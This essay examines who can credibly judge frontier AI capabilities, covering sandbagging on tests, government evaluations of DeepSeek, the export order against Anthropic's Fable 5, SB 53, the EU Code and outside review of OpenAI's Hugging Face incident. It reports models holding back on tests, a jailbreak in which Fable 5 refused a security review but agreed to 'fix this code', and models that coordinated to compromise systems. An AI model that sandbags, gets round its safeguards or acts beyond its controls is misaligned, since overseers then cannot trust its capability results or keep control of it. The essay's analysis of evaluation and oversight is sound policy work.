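| Chance that a dangerous model would hold back | Chance of a crossing after a clean result from the 90% test | The same, if the test never misses a model that tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 8% |

With the 90% test, the company has to be about 97.5% sure that a dangerous model would not hold back. If there is a 20% chance that it would, even an otherwise perfect test leaves too much doubt, and adding more questions will not help. The company needs evidence about the model's effort, or a method that works even when the model holds back, such as training it on correct answers.

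In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic begins its argument that its models are safe with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges in the report's list of limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that its models might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

Sandbagging cannot produce a false verdict of "crossed", because a model cannot find real security flaws by pretending to be less able. It therefore casts no doubt on OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. But it could have affected the company's judgments, in the same system card, that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had held back on those tests, and Astra had sandbagged in the company's experiments because it was told to. Still, OpenAI said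 its elicitation included prompts and supporting software, and that further training might reveal more ability. In the auditing game, training on a single correct answer exposed Cedar, although prompts did not.

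## Governments with a stake in the result

OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own models. Giving that job to a government would not necessarily remove the conflict of interest, because governments can also want a particular verdict. The American officials who accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the yield limit also opposed further limits on nuclear tests, and FDA officials spent a year working with Biogen on the case for aducanumab before they approved it. In 2025 and 2026, the US government judged AI models from a Chinese rival, from an American company it was feuding with, and from that company's main competitor.

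### What officials can gain from a verdict

A government can use a verdict of "dangerous" to justify new powers, bigger budgets, or restrictions on a company that officials already disliked. If the model is foreign, the verdict also helps domestic companies compete with it. A verdict that a domestic model is safe, or ahead of its rivals, helps the model sell abroad and reflects well on the government. The armed forces may want the same verdict for a model they plan to use.

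The Commerce Department has several of these interests. It promotes American business, licenses exports of sensitive technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government.

Officials can also call an AI company a risk when the dispute is over permitted uses of its models rather than their capabilities. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

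### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the Center published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to test leading Chinese models and to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence. Some in Congress would not have welcomed a reassuring result. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, had called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security".

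The Center compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST, the standards institute to which the Center belongs, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

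NIST later published scores for most of the same models. DeepSeek V3.1 was the company's best model at the time, and gpt-oss is an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 66% | 67% | 42% | 37% |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 74% | 47% | 50% | 40% |
| Software engineering | 63% | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 90% | 90% | 86% | 89% |
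| Advanced science | 87% | 79% | 71% | 79% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 92% | 67% | 73% | 78% |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek did trail far behind in hacking, but not in general knowledge. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests that NIST lists, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them and Opus 4 on three.

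The cost claim also depended on which models were compared. The Center said that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

### Was the evaluation biased?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He objected that the Center used private benchmarks nobody else could check, left out downloadable models such as Meta's Llama, and never tested American models for American bias. He also argued that the evaluation confused the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the risk of running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not. Hartford has a stake of his own because he makes uncensored AI models. He also overlooked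 that the comparison included gpt-oss, a downloadable American model.

His point about bias is the strongest. A test that counts only Chinese government narratives can embarrass only one side. The count could still be correct, but the interest of the Center's own government had influenced the choice of questions before any testing began.

The scores themselves look sound. CAISI disclosed that GPT-5 had solved hacking puzzles three times by finding answers online, and it caught no DeepSeek model doing so. Even if all three came from a single run of the 40 puzzles, they would add 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score, much less than its lead of about 33 points.

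The best reply to the charge of bias is that the Center's later work included results that did not suit the department. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that a new model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on 5 of 7 benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that Chinese model to be probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, so not all Chinese or downloadable models had weak security. The Center also used a prompt from the model's developer, which an evaluator who wanted a rival to look weak could easily have skipped, since the model's mathematics scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

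The Center and DeepSeek still disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models. By DeepSeek's figures, the lag was about two months, while the Center estimated about eight. V4 Pro came close to the leaders on public tests of science and mathematics. But on PortBench, the Center's private software test, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

Each side had chosen tests that supported its preferred answer, but the Center had committed to its set before seeing the results. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, but its result has some independent support, because V4 Pro also scored lower than Opus 4.6 (46% to 63%) on a mostly private reasoning test owned by the ARC Prize Foundation.

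The eight-month lag also depends on how the Center combined its tests. It estimated each model's ability from the questions the model solved, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. More weight on science and mathematics would have shortened the lag. Equal weighting is a reasonable judgment, but the eight-month figure is less exact than it sounds.

An outside group reached a similar view of the safeguards on DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skilled attackers got past them 98–100% of the time. The department's stake therefore showed in its choice of questions and even more in Lutnick's presentation, but there is little sign of it in the measurements.

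### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use them, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

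The officials' account reached the public mainly through the press. One official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also said Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

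Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company also said the government was among those that had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

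These accounts conflict on what the government told Anthropic and when. Different parts of the government may have given the company different messages, but neither side has published enough to resolve the conflict.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the evidence in more detail. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

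This comparison matters more than whether the jailbreak worked. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep users from Mythos 5's exceptional hacking ability. If much weaker models could do the same work, the bypass had not given anyone that ability. But Anthropic ran the test itself, while it was preparing to sell its shares to the public. A narrow bypass could also be an early sign that someone would find a broader one.

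Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, had read the research and supported Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had chosen to show her the research, but her description is specific enough that anyone with the report could challenge it.

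More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that OpenAI sold a service with similar abilities and faced no such order. Senator Mark Warner, who favors some limits on AI exports, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether security was the real motive.

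### An order without a published threshold

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control emerging technologies that matter for national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it applied, because people use AI models remotely and the rules do not cover remote access.

On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what standard the department had used. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions, including who had carried out the technical evaluation, whether other available models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Without answers, outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 had crossed a threshold or whether another company's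 model would have crossed it too.

On June 26, the deadline the members had set for a reply, the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. The government therefore gained more influence over Anthropic's later releases, which fixing one jailbreak did not require.

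Anthropic says that researchers from the Center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had justified the order. The department has published no measurement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on a biased test or made a political decision without testing. The public evidence was too weak to justify a complete shutdown, though it could have justified asking for a quick repair.

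### The request over GPT-5.6 Sol

While Anthropic was negotiating, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer. About 20 companies got access on June 26.

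The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to press reports summarized by Cyber Security News. The offices cited the model's advanced abilities and national security. Lutnick reportedly also advised against an unrestricted launch.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government and limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI judged Sol to be below its Critical level for hacking. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks for attacks but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the norm.

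| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Order, with threat of penalties | Request |
| Legal authority | Export-control law | None cited |
| Evidence made public | One reported jailbreak, mostly through Anthropic | OpenAI's own tests |
| Immediate effect | No access for any customer | About 20 approved companies |
| End of restrictions | June 30 | July 9 |

The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that officials acted against Anthropic only out of hostility, because they were also worried about a competitor's model. But they treated the two companies differently, perhaps partly because OpenAI cooperated before its launch, whereas Anthropic had already released its models and, by the officials' account, had refused to pause.

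OpenAI released Sol widely on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. Later that month, Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that officials had reason to worry about its abilities. But limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

### A voluntary test with classified cut-offs

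Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that avoided compulsory licensing. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), the executive order called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", a label for those with advanced hacking ability. Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access and help it select trusted partners who would get the model before everyone else.

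A White House official said the administration finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials briefed some companies that week. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, those companies still did not know who would review the models, how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn. The framework also left terms such as "state of the art" undefined.

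The executive order, as described, does not let the government block a release because of a bad result. But the Commerce Department had just shown it was willing to use export controls, and a voluntary test could supply the evidence for a compulsory order. A company that hands over its model therefore takes a risk and has some reason to give evaluators little help with elicitation.

It may still take part to avoid something worse. Let W be the cost of waiting for the review and L the loss from a forced withdrawal. If taking part lowers the chance of a withdrawal from p to p′, it pays when

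(p − p′)L > W.

Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $300 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $2 billion. The company should take part only if that lowers the chance of withdrawal by more than 15 percentage points. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because it let the government test Fable 5's safeguards and was still forced to withdraw the model three days after launch. A company can also hope for goodwill, federal contracts or a say in the rules. On June 30, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models. In August, OpenAI told the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which a White House official described as voluntary.

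The government gains from these tests even if they find nothing. Its agencies see new hacking tools before the public does, and can repair their systems or perhaps use the tools themselves. Officials who value that head start have a reason to call a model dangerous enough to be covered, while those who want American companies to release products quickly have a reason not to. If both the process and the scores stay classified, outsiders will not be able to tell which side prevailed.

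| Result | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores on public tests | The downloadable model and enough computing power |
| Scores on the Center's private tests | The questions, which the Center keeps to itself |
| American models' scores in the Center's July 2026 report | Versions with some of the developers' safeguards switched off |
| The bypass of Fable 5 | The Amazon researchers' report |
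| The decision that a model is "covered" | Access to a classified process |

A second government could check classified results without publishing them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's nuclear tests in 1988. British and American testers have already assessed a Chinese model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the latest leading models. The two allies had similar reasons to welcome that result, so a joint test of an American model, with Britain free to announce its own verdict, would be a better check on the US government.

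## Laws and proposals for outside testing of AI models

A developer's verdict on its own model is much easier to judge if the developer says which test result would have changed it. Zach Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review for AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom did so. Lawmakers and researchers have since tried to make developers publish their rules and to have outsiders run or check the tests.

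### Verdicts without a cut-off

OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model matched or beat human experts on three and was nearing the maximum score on the fourth. OpenAI still judged it below the High level, without saying what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones determined the verdict.

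The review also found signs of weak elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. With a cut-off of 0.5, the choice of scoring rule would have decided the verdict. Stein-Perlman admitted picking striking examples, because the companies had published too little for a systematic comparison.

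Reporting has improved since then. OpenAI gave numerical cut-offs for several of Astra's biology tests and now says that a useful report states which claim a test was designed to support. Anthropic publishes longer risk reports and has let METR review parts of them. But OpenAI's cut-offs do not settle the verdict, and in November 2026 Mowshowitz was still asking what biology score would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's threshold. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' chemical and biological test reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found areas where the companies still disclosed little.

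### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the most powerful models. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

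The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, described these requirements as flexible, with companies filling them in as they work out the best practices. This is sensible while nobody knows which tests work best, but it means that a company writes the promise the state will judge it by, which can reward vague thresholds.

SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation, so most of the cost of a proven breach would come from bad publicity and lost customers. Suppose the total cost is $100 million, and the safeguards required at a threshold cost $50 million. If the threshold is precise, the state might have a 90% chance of proving that the company ignored it, so ignoring it has an expected cost of $90 million. If the threshold is vague, the chance might be 10% and the expected cost $10 million. The company would therefore add the safeguards only if the threshold is precise. When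 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that its own wording was ambiguous.

A developer also chooses which document counts as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI now uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, although its High and Critical levels come from its Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in another document is probably harder to enforce under the law.

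*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, for example, came from a watchdog group.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, gives a more favorable account of SB 53. It presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what they say. Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat how much detail companies'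 frameworks must include as one of the main choices the state still has to make. Requiring more detail would be the most direct way to fix vague thresholds, and New York and Illinois, which have adopted similar laws, could copy the requirement.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside testing. Developers sign the Code voluntarily, as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the models after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

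A developer can skip the required outside tests in two cases. The first is when its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when it started looking for qualified testers early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

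The first exception avoids repeating expensive tests on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison itself, partly from scores on quick benchmark tests. A company that does a poor job of eliciting its model's capabilities will get lower scores, and those scores can then exempt it from the outside test that might have exposed the problem.

The second exception could apply often, because few organizations have both the expertise and the security to test these models. A developer that offers little time or poor access will also attract fewer evaluators. Even when outsiders test a model, the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

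### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an outside review depends on its terms of access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the models had done and why. None of them covered whether the models had reached the Critical level. The agreement also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behavior had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, although the models were compromising the company's own systems until July 19.

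METR had asked for more than this. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. About 95% of the copies that took part in the attack were of an unreleased model, which the reviewers could not run. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model.

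The reviewers also depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. Some of these overlapped with the first set.

To find out whether anything important was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the message board that the models had used to coordinate. They then tried to trace each message to a transcript. If a share m of the messages had come from missing transcripts, the chance that a sample of 100 would include at least one of them is

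1 − (1 − m)¹⁰⁰.

For m = 5%, this is more than 99%. The reviewers concluded that the models in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could use the same check whenever a company selects the evidence. The check was limited here because OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR could tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

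OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the review informed the company's own analysis. This does not make the review an endorsement, because the reviewers did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also reveals little about a company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with the same access as employees. Apollo was seeking that role for itself, but the July breach supports its argument, since OpenAI never intended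 to release the main model involved.

Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes models' internal workings). The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

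In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, who she said help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

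*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give Apollo's terms. The table compares these terms with Transluce's and with those of the Hugging Face review.

| | Hugging Face review | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | The models' behavior in the July incident | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Whether models try to undermine human control |
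| Redactions | OpenAI may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request them for non-public information | OpenAI may request them, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Other limits on publication | None stated | No results on internal-only models | No information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |

Transluce's last restriction is serious because its staff could not publish the result if they found dangerous behavior in a model like the one behind the July breach. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public would have to rely on that committee to act.

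The pilots also do little to check OpenAI's capability verdicts. They concentrate on alignment and safeguards, and none of the announced projects has an outsider decide whether a model is High or Critical. The pilots could still help indirectly. For example, if Apollo found that a model was willing to undermine its tests, OpenAI would have less reason to trust that model's low scores.

### Rivals testing each other

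In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran small-scale safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. A later plan for mutual testing reached the stage of formal contracts before the companies dropped it "for unknown reasons". The account of this later plan comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relayed a podcast's summary of earlier reporting to investors.

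A rival has a good reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, because a verdict of "crossed" could delay a competing product. That incentive would counter the weak elicitation that the 2025 review found in companies' tests of their own models. A rival might also exaggerate, but that would be difficult if it had to hand over a working exploit or a transcript that others could check.

Ehsan suggests several reasons why the companies might have backed out. Each company would have shown its closest competitor where its model was weak. The tester could also have used the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. And if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it in writing, the warning could help anyone who later sued. These explanations are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them. The risk of lawsuits may also make a voluntary agreement fragile, because a company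 that stays out avoids having such a warning on file.

Two companies that test each other's models every few months may also learn to go easy so that the other does the same. This would have been harder for the American and Soviet governments in 1988, because each measured an explosion with its own instruments. An AI company would have to rely on its rival for access to the model, and could quietly put little effort into elicitation.

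### What each rule would prevent

A developer that selects its evaluator can avoid a strict one. OpenAI selected all four of its assessors and must approve the individual Transluce employees who take part. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but an outside body could do this instead. A regulator could then assign evaluators from an approved list, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If the list were short, the main benefit would be that a developer could no longer drop an evaluator after an unwelcome result.

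Evaluators paid from a common fund need not fear losing a client's fees. METR and Transluce don't charge fees, but they still need computing power. METR estimates that the Hugging Face review used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI provided free. A fund could cover such costs, and if every large developer had to contribute, none could withhold its share from a critic.

Better access makes it harder for a developer to benefit from weak elicitation or from showing only favorable evidence. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators most need permission to train the model further, good supporting software, and a version of the model without safeguards. Without permission to train the model, they could not use the method that restored Cedar's scores in the UK institute's sandbagging experiment. Access to employees and internal records matters more for judging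 how the developer reached its own verdict.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them. Secrecy is difficult if the evaluator runs the test on the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to record every question. An evaluator with 200 secret questions that uses a different 40 on each model will have exposed them all after five models. The evaluator therefore needs either a steady supply of new questions, or a contract that forbids the developer to keep or study the questions and a way to check that it complies.

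Declaring the tests and cut-offs in advance stops either side from choosing the rule after seeing the score. A useful declaration would specify the version of the model, the tasks, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the score that counts as "crossed". Google DeepMind's 0.15 and 0.72 show why the number of attempts must be included. Barnett and Thiergart have also proposed that regulators make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the tasks represent the real danger and that elicitation was good enough.

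If the declaration were public, a developer could train its model on the tasks. An evaluator can avoid this by giving a sealed copy to a third party, or by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Both sides can later confirm that nobody changed the declaration.

A fixed plan may also miss an ability that nobody expected. One solution is to let evaluators add tests later. These tests could justify further investigation but could never overturn a declared result of "crossed". Extra tests would make false alarms more likely, so evaluators would need to repeat any surprising result with new tasks.

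Outsiders can also criticize a method before its results are final. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release its downloadable model gpt-oss and wanted to know how dangerous it could become if someone trained it to cause harm. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI first showed outside reviewers a draft of the method with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations. Reviewers who have seen only another model's results can't easily shape their advice to fit a preferred verdict.

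An outside assessor's right to publish prevents a company from hiding an unwelcome result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is fair for a security flaw that criminals could use, but without a fixed limit on the delay, a company could use it to block publication. Apollo's terms are a useful model for redactions because they let Apollo explain how missing evidence affects its conclusions.

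Evaluators should also disclose their own interests and working conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they were given. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to say which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Finally, an appeal lets someone other than the party that controls access decide the dispute. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but belongs to OpenAI's foundation. An outside appeal body would be more convincing if it could see the confidential evidence. Developers also need a right of appeal, because evaluators can be wrong too. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off two models, the company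 had no published standard it could use to contest the decision.

### Can the evaluators be trusted?

Evaluators that take no money from a developer still depend on it for access. METR, to its credit, acknowledges in its Hugging Face review that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. The staff stand by their main conclusions, but their account is direct evidence that dependence on access influences what evaluators publish.

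A legal right of access would do the most to protect evaluators' independence, because a company could not withdraw access after a critical report. Evaluators can also keep some independence by testing models after release without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization occasionally does this, though it cannot study unreleased models that way.

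Critics also suspect evaluators of leaning towards alarm. In an older essay, *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many evaluation groups share funders with organizations that lobby for compulsory evaluations. Those organizations are in effect campaigning for their sister groups' funding and jobs. Leicht adds that frightening results attract press attention, and that developers may welcome them as advertising.

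The Carnegie report comes from a small, closely connected community. One of its writers works at Transluce, and the report recommends strengthening Transluce's field. Other contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI, a California state agency and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. These ties give opponents an easy way to attack the recommendations, but do not make them wrong.

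METR's record does not suggest a simple bias towards alarm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it criticized the company's evidence. If an evaluator publishes its methods, readers who discount its opinions can still check its measurements.

Leicht proposes turning evaluators into ordinary businesses with no political mission and having governments or civil society groups hire them. This would separate the people who run tests from those who campaign for testing. But if developers hired the evaluators, the evaluators would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

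Commercial evaluators may also hope to be bought by the companies whose models they test. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor that might want such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could reduce this problem if the periods are long enough.

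The last objection is that outsiders may not be able to do the work. The reviewers at OpenAI had only six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the reviewers' warning that relying on AI in this way could weaken their investigation. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the models it was examining. The reviewers found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

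More time and staff would have reduced this problem, and a model from another developer would have been a useful check, but security concerns make both harder to arrange. A company has good reason not to send its most sensitive files to a small nonprofit that a foreign intelligence service could break into, or to a competitor's AI system. If evaluators work on the company's premises, the files can stay there, but the company still controls the computers, the data and the length of the visit. A government could instead pay for a secure laboratory where evaluators from several organizations test models on equipment that no developer controls.
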